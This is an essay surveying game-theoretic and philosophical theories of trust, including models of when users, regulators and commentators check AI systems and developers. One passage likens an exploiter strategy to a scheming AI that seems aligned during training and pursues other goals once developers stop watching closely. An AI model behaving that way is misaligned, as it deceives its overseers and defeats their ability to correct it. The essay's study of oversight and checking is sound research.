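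Raub points out that in such games a small share of committed trustees can support much honest behaviour. With one journey, the first wholesaler needs more than 2/3 of traders to be committed. Each additional journey reduces the share he needs by a third, to 4/9 with two journeys and 8/27 with three. With ten, 2 committed traders in 100 are enough. Raub acknowledges that these models assume a very high degree of rationality, since everyone has to revise their beliefs correctly and choose honesty or theft in exactly the right proportions. But the basic difficulty does not depend on such precision, because people who lack a good character have a reason to build a good record whenever such a record is valuable.

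Dasgupta described reputation as a capital asset in which both honest and dishonest people invest, so both may behave honestly. Good conduct may therefore come from character or from strategy, and the difference may not show until the trustee has nothing more to gain from a good name. This is a problem for anyone who judges a trustee by its past behaviour, including people who test AI agents.

The model leaves even the committed trader's motive open. Raub notes that the results are essentially the same if some trustees have no opportunity to exploit trust. A trader whose conscience stops her would have the same role in the model as one who can't sell the goods without the wholesaler's signature.

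### Williamson's objection

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993) that calculating whether a risk is worth taking should not be called trust, writing that "calculative trust is a contradiction in terms". In his view, the probabilities, possible losses and safeguards explain why someone took a commercial risk, and saying that he trusted adds nothing. Williamson reserved the word for a few close relationships, such as those between family members, friends and lovers.

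Williamson was unwilling to call the Hambros manager's decision trust, and the manager's own description supports him. The manager called the decision "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity" and the banker's usual gamble. Williamson was also unwilling to speak of trust in the most disturbing of Coleman's examples, in which a lonely schoolgirl lets a boy walk her home through some woods and he assaults her. Williamson thought she had misjudged the risk or had been unable to think of a polite refusal in time.

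He also thought that the friendly word could do harm, because innocent people may take it literally while cynics know better. The two-round game partly supports him. If the second wholesaler hears that 75 per cent of traders have proved trustworthy, he may assume that they all have consciences, when a third of them plan to steal in the last round.

The legal scholar Richard Craswell replied in *On the Uses of "Trust"* (1993). As Furlong reports his argument, a theorist can use "trust" to label a kind of behaviour and then explain that behaviour by probabilities. The word is not redundant, because it names what the theory has to explain. Craswell also considered people who believe they act for reasons other than calculation. If they always do what a calculating person would do, the calculative theory explains their conduct more simply and can leave out their states of mind.

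On the first journey, a trader committed to always bringing the money back does what a calculating trader might also do. On the last journey, she still brings it back, whereas a trader who cared only about money would keep it. An economist can make her fit the theory by treating guilt as one of her payoffs, but the explanation then depends partly on her state of mind.

Calculation and trust may also belong to different stages of a relationship. Someone can think hard about whether to go into business with a friend and, once he has decided to, stop calculating whether the friend will rob him. Williamson's objection is most convincing against theorists who use "trust" only for the initial decision.

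### What one probability hides

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who build computer models of the mind, agree with Williamson that if trust were only a probability, social scientists could do without the word. But they think the probability results from other beliefs, and that we need to understand those beliefs.

Castelfranchi and Falcone return to the schoolgirl and imagine that her father asks his son about the boy. He would ask about the boy's character, education and morals, rather than how probable an assault was, and would have no interest in the colour of the boy's car. They argue that Coleman's theory can't explain why only some facts are relevant, though he rightly emphasised that trustors need information. A defender of Coleman could answer that a fact is relevant if it changes *p*. That is true, but the father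 needs some idea of how the boy's mind works to know which facts change *p*.

In their own model, the trustor has separate beliefs about whether the trustee can do the task, whether she is willing and will persist, and whether circumstances will allow it. Each belief has a strength between 0 and 1, and the degree of trust is the product of the three strengths. Three traders could each have a 60 per cent chance of bringing the money back, for different reasons. The first is a good saleswoman on a safe road but has only a 60 per cent chance of staying honest. The second is completely honest but has only a 60 per cent chance of finding buyers. The third is honest and skilled, but there are bandits on her road.

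If each failure would cost the wholesaler the same, then under Coleman's rule the wholesaler should trust none of the three, since 60 per cent is below 2/3. But each trader calls for a different remedy. A fine of 6 for theft would keep the first honest. It would not help with the second, who needs training, or the third, who needs an escort. Someone who knew only that *p* was 0.6 would not know which remedy to choose.

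Castelfranchi and Falcone also claim that people may decide differently at the same overall probability, depending on whether they doubt the trustee or the circumstances. Coleman's rule can account for some of this. If the wholesaler would hate losing his stock to a thief more than to a flood, he can count the theft as a larger loss. Castelfranchi and Falcone's idea of an acceptable level of damage is harder to fit into the rule. Under Coleman's rule, a wholesaler who could lose 1,000 to gain 5 should still trust if *p* is above 99.5 per cent. They allow him to refuse at any probability short of certainty, because he could not bear the loss.

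Their formula multiplies the three strengths, which is correct only if the strengths are independent, but Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves observe that a capable trustee copes better with difficult circumstances. A trader who knows the back roads, for example, is less likely to meet the bandits. Their objection still applies to the models in this tradition, including the more elaborate ones. Raub says that he is concerned with the trustee's incentives to abuse trust and not with her ability to honour it.

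The omission can mislead a wholesaler who judges by results. In the two-round game, a trader who comes back with nothing must be a thief, so the next wholesaler refuses her. But if there are bandits on the road, she may be honest. Raub describes the resulting problem in repeated games. If the wholesaler forgives every loss, an uncommitted trader will rob him and blame the bandits, but if he never forgives one, he will eventually give up an honest partner. He does best to withhold his trust for a time after some losses, even though he can't tell which were thefts.

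## Trust as checking less often

In most repeated trust games, the wholesaler learns what the trader has done without having to check. In practice he may have to count the unsold goods, question her customers and compare prices at other markets. If each season's check takes him a day, he also has to decide how often to do it. On one view, to trust someone is to rely on her without checking much, so how often he checks shows how much he trusts her. *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò 2023) finds this idea in many earlier writers, including Annette Baier, who wrote that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits".

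This view separates trusting from cooperating. If a wholesaler hands a trader his stock every season but sends a clerk to follow her, he cooperates with her fully but trusts her little. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, object that game theorists usually count the cooperative choice itself as trust, so they cannot test whether trust leads people to cooperate. An observer can count checks directly, whether a person or a language model makes them, but has to infer attitudes.

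### Checking in a repeated game

Evolutionary game theorists assume that players copy others who earn more instead of working out the best strategy, so strategies that earn more tend to spread through a population.

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) uses this method to study when people would stop checking a machine. In one example, a sales chatbot cooperates by recommending products that suit the customer and defects by pushing expensive ones. The customer cooperates by continuing to use it and defects by asking for a human. The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up 1 point each round to give the other player 2. Two cooperators therefore gain 1 point each, two defectors gain nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator gains 2 while the cooperator loses 1. The population has 100 players, each pair plays 50 rounds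 on average, and a player gives up 0.25 points to find out what a partner did.

Each player follows one of five strategies. Some always cooperate and some always defect, and neither kind ever checks. Tit-for-tat players cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move, so they have to check every round, and each check lowers their payoff. Trust-based cooperators start by playing tit-for-tat, but once a partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, they check only one round in four on average and otherwise cooperate without checking. If a check reveals a defection, they go back to tit-for-tat. Exploiters cooperate until they have won their partner's trust and then defect in every round.

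Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each spend 12.5 on checks and keep 37.5, while two trust-based cooperators each spend about 3.7 and keep 46.3. An exploiter who meets a trust-based cooperator goes undetected for four rounds on average and ends up with about 10, much less than it would have earned by staying honest. If the trust-based cooperator checked only one round in 25, the exploiter would go undetected for about 21 rounds and end up with 45, close to the 49 that two cooperators who checked this rarely would each earn when playing each other.

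Han and colleagues found that trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when each check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat did about as well when checks were free, and most players always defected when the reduction was large. Trust-based cooperators did best with an intermediate rate of checking, because frequent checks reduced their payoff too much and rare ones let exploiters succeed. Adding the two trust-based strategies to the population usually increased cooperation. It reduced cooperation when checks had little effect on payoffs and the trust-based cooperators seldom checked, since tit-for-tat players would have caught the exploiters.

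Han and colleagues varied the stakes by multiplying every payoff except the cost of a check. When relationships lasted 20 rounds on average, trust-based cooperators did well at moderate stakes. At a tenth of the usual stakes, checks cost too much relative to the gains from cooperation, and most players always defected. At a thousand times the usual stakes, exploiters took over. Han and colleagues attribute this to the huge gain from even one betrayal, but the gains from future cooperation grew by the same factor. The copying rule may explain part of the result, because larger payoffs also make players copy their more successful neighbours more reliably. In longer relationships, trust-based cooperators survived at higher stakes.

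### Easier games and honest mistakes

Perret and colleagues tried the same strategies, with the same costs, in two games where cooperation is easier to achieve. In the Snowdrift game, a snowdrift blocks two drivers. Each would like the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who goes alone wastes the day, so each wants to cooperate only if the other will.

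Trust-based cooperators were common in all three games, but they increased cooperation most where the temptation to defect was high, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They made little difference to cooperation in the Stag Hunt, because players who always cooperate can do well there without checking their partners. Perret and colleagues measure trust by the share of players who reduce their checks after a partner has behaved well, so they do not count players who always cooperate as trusting, even though those players check least.

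The results change when players sometimes defect by accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players slips, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and cooperation breaks down. A trust-based cooperator usually misses the slip because it isn't checking in that round. When players made these errors, trust-based strategies increased cooperation even in the Stag Hunt, and in the prisoner's dilemma they helped most when players slipped in 2 or 3 per cent of rounds. The wholesaler who could not tell theft from losses to bandits had to decide how many losses to forgive. A trust-based cooperator faces fewer such decisions because it doesn't see every defection.

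After one observed defection, the trusting strategy never trusts that partner again, although Perret and colleagues acknowledge that real relationships can recover. They also fixed the threshold and the rate of checking in advance instead of letting them evolve. Their model gives the exploiter exact information about when its partner will start checking less often. They compare the exploiter to a scheming AI system, which appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues other goals once the developers stop watching closely.

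### Users and developers of AI

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to users of AI and the companies that develop it. In each of ten rounds, a user decides whether to adopt a developer's system. The user gains 4 from adopting a safe system and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 from each adoption, pays 0.5 per round to make the system safe, and pays a fine when a user adopts an unsafe one. The table shows the user's earnings per round, calculated from the paper's formulas, if a check costs 0.5.

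| User's strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never checks | 4.00 | -0.80 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 |
| Checks every round and adopts if the last round was safe | 3.50 | -0.58 |
| The same, but checks less after three safe rounds | 3.76 | -0.58 |
| The same, but checks less after three unsafe rounds | 3.50 | -0.32 |

Suppose the fine is only 0.1. A developer earns 3.9 per round from users who never check if its system is unsafe, and 3.5 if it is safe. A user who checks adopts an unsafe system only once in ten rounds, which brings the developer 0.39 per round. If everyone adopts at first and at least 12 users in 100 check, developers therefore earn more by being safe. But each user prefers to leave the checking to others, because a user who never checks earns the most from a safe developer. As checking declines, unsafe development becomes more profitable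 again.

Bashir and colleagues found this pattern when a check cost 0.5, with developers switching back and forth between safe and unsafe systems. When checks cost little, developers became safe and stayed safe. When a check cost 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and the users then gave up on AI.

They also worked out which outcomes are stable, meaning that they persist when a few players try something else. Universal adoption of safe AI is stable if the fine exceeds the cost of safety. Universal adoption of unsafe AI is stable if the fine is lower than that cost and users still get some benefit. If unsafe AI would harm users, the outcome in which developers build it and nobody adopts it is stable however large the fine, because developers who sell nothing pay no fines. A heavy fine can therefore sustain the adoption of safe AI, but may not bring it about once users are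 rejecting unsafe AI.

In another version, 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error instead of copying one another. Most developers developed safely when the checking cost was 1 and unsafely when it was 2. When the players tried a random strategy 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, 56 per cent of developers remained safe at a cost of 2. Random experimentation keeps a few users checking, which is enough to make unsafe development risky.

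Developers in this model are either always safe or always unsafe, so none can win users' trust and then exploit it. Once a user has seen three safe rounds, the developer is certain to stay safe and every later check is wasted. The model supports the claim that easy checks encourage developers to be safe from the start, but it can't show how often users should check a developer who might change.

### Relying on a regulator's reputation

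In Bashir and colleagues' model, the fine is automatic. The earlier *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who choose whether to enforce the rules and who earn money when users adopt AI. It treats adopting a system as trusting it, and so equates trust with cooperation, which Perret and colleagues reject. If users cannot tell good regulators from bad ones, enforcement costs a regulator money and brings it nothing. No regulator then enforces the rules, so developers ignore them however severe the official penalty.

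Alalawi and colleagues considered two remedies. Governments can reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, which produces some safe development if the AI is not too risky for users. But as more developers comply, there are fewer to catch, and the reward no longer covers the cost of looking for them. Alternatively, users can adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. If adoption brings the regulator 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator that enforces the rules keeps 3.5, while a lax one gets nothing because users stay away. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses money by enforcing the rules, so this remedy works only when enforcement costs are fairly low.

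Users in this model learn the regulator's reputation at no cost. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) adds journalists and other commentators, who can either investigate at a cost or guess. For example, a guess might be wrong half the time, and a commentator might gain 1 in reputation for a correct recommendation and lose 1 for a wrong one. If users follow the recommendations, investigating then earns 1 more than guessing on average, so it is worthwhile at a cost of 0.5 but not at 5. When commentators reported accurately on developers, developers built safe systems and regulators stopped enforcing the rules because enforcement was no longer needed. When commentators reported on regulators instead, safety still depended on enforcement.

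In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play these games. Copies of one model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large (both from 2024), took the roles of user, developer and regulator and were told the payoffs. When users' trust was made conditional on the regulator's reputation in single-round games, GPT-4o's players became more trusting and compliant, while Mistral Large's users refused to trust and its developers and regulators defected. Each model behaved this way whether enforcement cost 0.5 or 5. Evolutionary theory predicts cooperation at the low cost and a breakdown at the high one, so each model matched the theory at only one of the two costs.

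Balabanova and colleagues' language-model version came closer to the theory. Commentators investigated when reputation was valuable enough, and regulators did not enforce the rules when commentators were watching developers. But when commentators watched regulators, developers were less safe than the theory predicted. Such games show how particular models respond to a table of payoffs. The difference between GPT-4o's and Mistral Large's results is a reason not to use either model as a stand-in for the public.

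### Putting a number on trust

Loi and colleagues want to measure how much one party trusts another, a problem philosophers have mostly neglected. They start from Coleman's expected gain, *pG* - (1 - *p*)*L*, which they call the stakes. The probability of success, *p*, depends on how much the trustor plans to monitor, since supervision usually makes success more likely. Their measure applies only if the stakes are positive. Trust decreases with monitoring when the trustee's reliability is fixed, and increases with the stakes when the amount of monitoring is fixed.

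In one example, Claire is a chief executive whose employees are starting a project. Success would bring $150,000 and failure would cost $100,000. She thinks the team has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding unsupervised and an 86 per cent chance if she spends $65,000 on monitoring. The project's expected value is therefore $50,000 without monitoring and $115,000 with it, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

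In the version of the formula used for Claire, the level of trust is 1/(1 + *I*), where *I* is the sum of 1/stakes over each dollar of monitoring, from zero to the amount she plans to spend. The stakes rise steadily from $50,000 to $115,000, so *I* is the natural logarithm of 115/50, or about 0.83. Claire's trust is therefore 1/1.83, or 55 per cent of full trust. She is 86 per cent confident of success, but that confidence comes partly from her own supervision.

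Claire's trust also does not follow from her estimates of profit. Monitoring costs $65,000 and raises the expected return by the same amount, so she expects to make $50,000 whether she monitors or not. Another chief executive with the same estimates might not monitor at all and would score 100 per cent.

### Not checking without trusting

People may check less for reasons other than trust. A manager may be too lazy to read his staff's reports, and a patient may have no other doctor within 200 miles. In *Trust or Check?*, users who have seen three unsafe rounds also check less, because they have stopped using the product. This last case is easy to exclude because trust, on this view, is reliance with little checking, and those users no longer rely on the developer.

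Perret and colleagues can partly answer the objection about the lazy manager. They do not count players who always cooperate as trusting, and a manager who never read any reports resembles those players. But if he read them carefully for a month and then lost interest, his behaviour looks like growing trust. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could slip a serious error into one of the few reports he still reads. A manager who had trusted his staff should start checking again, whereas a bored one might not bother. This test works only if the manager still checks occasionally.

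Loi and colleagues reply that a patient with only one doctor has low trust in him if she expects little from him. Their formula does not fully support this reply, because it gives a score of 100 per cent to anyone who does no monitoring and has positive stakes. Suppose Claire could not supervise her team and gave it a 41 per cent chance of success. Her expected gain would be only $2,500, but she would score the same as if she were certain the team would succeed. At 39 per cent she would expect a loss, and the measure would no longer apply.

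Loi and colleagues also discuss a trustor who stops monitoring because of a threat, and a trustee so forgetful that supervision is useless. The lack of monitoring does not show that the trustee is trustworthy in either case. They accept this, and conclude that a trustor can highly trust someone she does not consider very trustworthy. They use their measure to describe the trustor's reliance, not to define trustworthiness.

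The view is harder to apply to a machine that nobody can check. Loi and colleagues allow for high trust where close monitoring is impossible, provided that the user expects to benefit. They add that levels of trust can be compared only between similar contexts, including similarity in the resources monitoring takes and what it can achieve. People who check an opaque system less often than a transparent one therefore do not necessarily trust it more. Han and colleagues' model assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Without such checks, its players could only cooperate blindly or refuse, and Perret and colleagues count neither as trust. A user who expects to benefit from an uncheckable machine could therefore have full trust under Loi and colleagues' version of the view and none under the other.

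## The case that trustworthiness is more than reliability

A wholesaler who has stopped checking on a trader may still wonder what kind of person she is. Many philosophers would say that a trader who is certain to return his money is trustworthy if she acts from duty, but not if she acts only from fear of being caught. They have proposed several theories of what the frightened trader lacks, but under some of them she is trustworthy too.

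### Betrayal and disappointment

The argument usually starts from Annette Baier's contrast between betrayal and disappointment. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier describes customers who learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food in their local shop. They may have to keep buying food there, and they may rely on other people's fear of the new security guards, but they no longer trust those people. They can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, which gives him a reason to take precautions, or on any concern he has for their safety. Baier counts only the second kind of reliance as trust.

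Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, explains the contrast by distinguishing a prediction that someone will do something from a normative expectation that they should. A woman who has worked late may predict that her partner will wash the dishes, because he usually does on such evenings, even though it is her turn and she doesn't expect it of him. On another evening it may be his turn, so she expects it of him, but she doesn't predict that he will do it because he often forgets. Someone can betray us only by failing to meet a normative expectation. Dormandy argues that people who rely on each other's self-interest have only predictions. If the buyer of a house pulls out on the day of signing, the seller may well be annoyed but would have no grounds for feeling betrayed.

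This is good evidence that trusting people involves expecting something of them, but weaker evidence about what makes them trustworthy. The frightened trader returns the money she ought to return, so the wholesaler cannot accuse her of betraying him. Complaints of this kind also don't always depend on trust. A man who lends money to a brother he has never trusted can still justifiably resent it when the brother breaks his promise to repay. So anyone who thinks the frightened trader is untrustworthy needs a further argument about motives.

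### Goodwill

Baier defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. On this view, we can feel betrayed because we relied on someone's goodwill towards us, and the frightened trader may have none.

Richard Holton's best-known objection concerns a confidence trickster. Suppose a man pretends to have lost his wallet and asks a kind stranger for the train fare home. His plan depends on the stranger's goodwill, yet he does not trust her. Relying on someone's goodwill is therefore not enough for trust. The example is a weaker objection to the idea that goodwill makes people trustworthy, because the stranger may deserve trust even though the man does not trust her.

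Baier herself provides a better counterexample to that idea. A babysitter decides that the nursery would look nicer in purple and starts painting. Even if he means well, he has acted untrustworthily, because he has taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to him. People can also object to being trusted. Someone whose acquaintance counts on her for daily emotional support may well object to being counted on, though she would hardly mind being thought kind.

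In 1996 Karen Jones tried to repair the theory by adding that the trustor expects the other person to be favourably moved by the thought that he is counting on her. This explains unwelcome trust, but it doesn't exclude the trickster, who expects the same of his victim. Zac Cogley's repair excludes the trickster more successfully because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cogley thinks that trusting someone includes believing that she owes us goodwill, and the trickster does not believe that his victim owes him anything.

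It is also unclear what goodwill is. If it means friendly feeling, we don't need it to trust a stranger who gives us directions in a foreign city. If it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, then having goodwill only means having some positive motive, which may have nothing to do with the trustor. Jones later reached this conclusion and gave up the theory because of it.

### Holding people responsible

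Holton distinguished trust from mere reliance, such as our reliance on an alarm clock, by the trustor's attitude rather than the trustee's motive. He argued that to trust someone is to rely on her from the participant stance, which means treating her as responsible for what she does and being ready to feel betrayed if she lets us down.

Katherine Hawley objected that people can take the participant stance without trusting. Suppose her partner comes to rely on her to cook dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person, but he knows she does not want dinner to become a matter of trust, so he has no reason to feel betrayed if she doesn't cook one evening. Jones also pointed out that people sometimes fail us by accident, so a readiness to feel betrayed does not determine when the feeling would be justified.

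Margaret Urban Walker developed Holton's idea by saying that when we trust people, we expect them to behave as they should. She did not require any particular motive, so a trustworthy person may act from goodwill, pride in her job or even fear of penalties. Walker agrees with Baier that trust is more than prediction, but does not object to the frightened trader's motive.

### Responding to someone who counts on you

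Jones's later theory does exclude the frightened trader. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones begins by asking why we need the word "trustworthy" when we already have "reliable". People can build embankments against a river, but the river can't anticipate what they will do. A dog can anticipate another dog's attack. Human beings can also recognise that someone else's plans depend on them and that he will be worse off if they don't act as he assumes. They can then treat his dependence as a reason to act.

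Most strategic reasoning doesn't include this last step. Share traders constantly work out what other traders expect, but none of them buys or sells because somebody else is depending on it. The wholesaler and the trader reason the same way when they use backward induction. Jones thinks the word "trustworthy" is worth having because it picks out people who take the last step and encourages others to become like them.

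On her definition, people are trustworthy towards someone in some area of life if they are competent in it and would treat the fact that he was counting on them as a compelling reason to act. A more urgent reason can still override a compelling one. People may treat someone's reliance as compelling out of friendship, professional conscientiousness or other motives. Philip Pettit and Victoria McGeer defend a similar theory, in which the trustor expects the other person to give weight to his evident reliance.

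Jones argues that fear cannot play the same part. A frightened employee may keep careful track of what her manager wants, but only to work out what he is likely to punish. If she knows that he can't punish her on one occasion, she will no longer care that he is counting on her, even if she still fears him in general. Jones's test depends on changing the circumstances, however, and the wholesaler will never meet the frightened trader in circumstances where her different reason changes how she acts. A risk-assessment theorist will ask why the wholesaler should care about that reason.

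Jones answers that the risk-assessment view makes the word "trustworthy" useless. If it covers people who act from fear, habit, vanity or love, she argues, they have nothing in common except that they do what we need, and nobody could have a theory of how to produce more of them. This goes too far, because in the repeated trust game, making future business more likely gives any trader who values that business more reason to be honest, whatever she wants the money for. Jones herself recommends reducing conflicts of interest to make people more trustworthy, as a game theorist would, but she explains its effect differently. She thinks most people already feel some pull from the fact that others depend on them, and will act on it if they have less to lose.

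The main objection to theories of this kind is that people can trust someone who doesn't know it. A father may trust his daughter's flatmate, whom he has never met, to call an ambulance if his daughter collapses. This is a serious problem for McGeer and Pettit, who think a trustor has to make his reliance clear. It is less of a problem for Jones's definition of trustworthiness, which concerns what the flatmate would do if she knew that the father was counting on her.

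A trustworthy person may also have to disappoint the trustor's expectation. Faulkner imagines a thirsty traveller who asks a homesteader for water from his well. The homesteader refuses and goes inside. The traveller takes him to be untrustworthy, but dead livestock have poisoned the well and the homesteader has gone to fetch clean water. Jones can accommodate this case if the traveller was really counting on the homesteader for safe water. A theory that defined trustworthiness as doing what the trustor expects would wrongly judge the homesteader untrustworthy.

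Someone can believe that trustworthiness is more than reliability without believing that it is a moral virtue or always good. Members of a mafia can be trustworthy to one another in carrying out their crimes. Jones adds the example of a spy who has infiltrated the command of a genocidal army. Both the army and its enemies count on her, so she can be trustworthy to one side only by being untrustworthy to the other. Honesty, by contrast, could never require anyone to lie, though justice might.

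### Keeping commitments

Hawley's own theory explains why her partner has no grounds for complaint about dinner. She argues that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. Hawley has not committed to cooking. Similarly, she says that colleagues who plan to buy her champagne would rather she did not trust them to do so, because they want to give her a treat instead of meeting an obligation.

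The commitment may be explicit or implicit, and the trustee need not have made it to the trustor. If a girl promises her friend a lift home from a party, the friend's parents can trust the girl to keep her promise even if she does not know they are relying on it. Hawley's account therefore avoids the problem of the unaware trustee.

Hawley also drops any requirement about motive, writing that "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive". If the frightened trader has promised to return the money and is certain to do so, she is as trustworthy in that matter as the trader with a conscience. For Hawley, trustworthiness differs from reliability in that it involves having a commitment to keep. A reliable person who has made no commitment, like Kant on his walks, is simply predictable.

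Andrew Kirton's counterexample comes from a shipwreck in which some officers were relatively safe in lifeboats while enlisted men struggled in the water. One enlisted man trusted the naval rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first. They kept it, and he felt betrayed because they had nearly let him drown. If he really did trust them, people can trust others to act against their commitments. Hawley allows for implicit commitments, so she could reply that the rescuers also had an implicit commitment to save whoever was in most danger. But if we can find an implicit commitment wherever someone feels betrayed, we can no longer use her theory to tell in advance when trust is appropriate.

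Jason D'Cruz objects to the other half of the theory, on which we distrust people when we believe they have a commitment but do not rely on them to keep it. He describes a financier who buys insurance that pays out if certain borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers are committed to repaying their loans and doesn't rely on them to do so, but it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them.

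Each of these theories handles some case badly. In *The Value of Trust*, Thomas Simpson thinks this is because philosophers are looking for a single attitude where there are several. People use the word "trust" inventively in different settings, so a theory can be right about trust between friends but wrong about trust in naval rescuers. If he is right, a counterexample to one theory gives little support to its rivals, including the view that trustworthiness is only reliability.

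### Two sexist employers

Critics of Hardin often use the example of a sexist employer, but its two versions do not pose the same problem for him. In the first, from Nancy Nyquist Potter, the employer treats the women on his staff well only because he believes he would otherwise face legal sanctions. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article argues that women who know this can predict his behaviour, but that he could disappoint them, not betray them.

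Hardin can agree that this employer is not trustworthy. The employer does not value his relationships with the women and would get rid of them if he easily could, so he does not meet the condition of encapsulated interest. He resembles the husband who stays with his wife only because the courts would punish him for leaving. The case is instead a problem for Walker and Hawley, since the employer behaves as he should and keeps whatever commitments he has made.

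Carolyn McLeod, who wrote the encyclopedia article, made the case harder by changing the motive. In her version, the employer treats the women reasonably well because he wants to keep his relationships with them, but he wants this so that he can daydream about having sex with them. Hardin's theory seems to make him trustworthy, because he has taken enough of the women's interests into account to preserve the relationships. McLeod thinks the women would deny that he was trustworthy if they knew why he employed them. She concludes that Hardin has described only reliability.

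A defender of Hardin can ask what the women trust their employer to do. In the passage recorded by InterPARES Trust, Hardin requires the trustee to take the trustor's interests seriously "in the relevant matter". If the women trust their employer to regard them as colleagues and not as sexual objects, he is ignoring the relevant interest, and Hardin can call him untrustworthy. If they trust him only to pay them fairly, his daydreams do not affect that interest, and he may be trustworthy about pay and nothing else.

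This is a good answer to the case as McLeod tells it, but the second half commits Hardin to saying that an employer can be trustworthy about pay even if his only reason for paying fairly is demeaning. Some people will accept this, because calling someone trustworthy about pay is not praising his character. Others will think that his reason makes him untrustworthy even about pay.

Accounts of trustworthiness based on goodwill share Hardin's problem with bad reasons, because goodwill, like self-interest, can rest on attitudes that give people reason to withhold their trust. In a note, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third employer, who truly cares about his female staff, but sexist stereotypes about women's intelligence shape his care. The women might reasonably not trust him to judge their work.

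### What kind of theorist was Hardin?

How much McLeod's case damages Hardin's account depends on what Hardin was trying to define, and philosophers classify the account in two ways. The earlier encyclopedia article treats encapsulated interest as a risk-assessment view. The current article also cites Hardin as a risk-assessment theorist, but then discusses his account first among the theories in which the trustee's motive matters.

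On either reading, Hardin has a problem with one of the two employers. If he was assessing risk, motives matter to him only as evidence of future conduct. The daydreaming employer is then no counterexample, because he is trustworthy for as long as he can be relied on to behave well. But the same is true of the employer who fears the law, so Hardin can no longer deny that he is trustworthy. If the motive is part of the definition, Hardin can deny it, but he has to explain why self-interest in keeping a relationship makes someone trustworthy when self-interest in avoiding a fine does not.

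Hardin's wording allows a third reading, in which encapsulated interest is the usual ground for trust but not a complete definition of trustworthiness. The InterPARES passage presents it as one of the most important and commonplace reasons for thinking someone trustworthy, which suggests that there are others. If so, a single odd employer is only a weak objection. The reading also fits Hardin's acceptance that trust can rest on a person's character, but it leaves him without a definition of trustworthiness to set against those of his critics.

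Jones attacks more directly, with an example that Hardin took from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer repeatedly lends army money to a merchant called Trifonov, and both profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the last loan and denies that they had any arrangement. Jones concludes that even while Trifonov was repaying the money, the officer's dependence never counted as a reason for him, but merely showed him what he had to do to keep profiting.

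Hardin could say that the story illustrates his theory because it shows the endgame effect. On his account, the officer should have expected Trifonov to stop being trustworthy once their dealings were about to end. Jones and Hardin would make the same prediction about the last loan, but they disagree about the earlier ones, which Trifonov repaid in full. Hardin would say he was trustworthy then, while Jones would say he was only behaving as a trustworthy man would.

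Another defence is that people may adopt someone's interests out of love, and those who love us can betray us. Dormandy replies that the possibility of betrayal comes from the love, not from the encapsulated interest. Without the love, the trustee has only a desire to continue a useful relationship, and the theory does not explain why the trustor may expect anything of her.

### Trustworthiness without an incentive

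Simpson also challenges Hardin's account as an explanation of how people behave, which is what Hardin meant it to be. Simpson argues that self-interested responses to outside rewards and sanctions cannot alone explain many socially important forms of trustworthiness. He thinks moral character is a plausible explanation of some of them.

Suppose an executor alone knows that a dead friend left money to a distant niece. The friendship can't continue, and the executor could keep the money without harming her reputation. If she gives the niece the money, encapsulated interest does not explain why, though her conscience may.

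Hardin allowed for character too, so the disagreement that remains after Simpson's argument is about how much ordinary trustworthiness would survive without incentives, which is partly an empirical question. But a form of trustworthiness can be rare and still be important, like that of an executor, whom most people will need only once.

*The Value of Trust* adds that someone who accepts another person's trust as a reason may stay reliable in more circumstances than someone who complies because of a threat. A risk-assessment theorist can agree, because they already treat motives as evidence about conduct.

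Simpson's example of the egoist is harder to accommodate in this way. An egoist cares about others only so far as their welfare affects her own. She can see that trusting people gets more done than threatening or deceiving them, so she may trust and cooperate whenever it benefits her. Simpson thinks an account of trust is inadequate if an egoist could endorse everything it says about trust's value, because trust also connects people and expresses respect. Since this argument is about why trust matters to us, Hardin could accept it and still maintain that incentives explain most of the trust we see.

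### Faulkner's problem of trust

Faulkner believes that what he calls the problem of trust comes from assuming that only a forecast can justify relying on someone. The problem arises when relying on the other person could turn out badly, the two parties will deal only once or a known number of times, and the trustor knows nothing about the other's motives except that people in that position generally have some reason to let him down. The trustor then has no grounds for a favourable forecast, so relying on the other person seems irrational, yet people do hand over money to strangers in one-off investment games.

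Hardin's theory doesn't help here because it requires a continuing relationship. Faulkner also considers the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate fairly with others who share the disposition, since people with a reputation for cheating get fewer chances to cooperate. This argument works only if cooperators can recognise one another or are common enough for mistakes not to matter. Faulkner compares the trustor to a blue jay that avoids the foul-tasting monarch butterfly and is fooled into also avoiding the viceroy, which looks like a monarch but is good to eat. The number of imitators in a population depends on its particular history, and the trustor is assumed not to know such facts.

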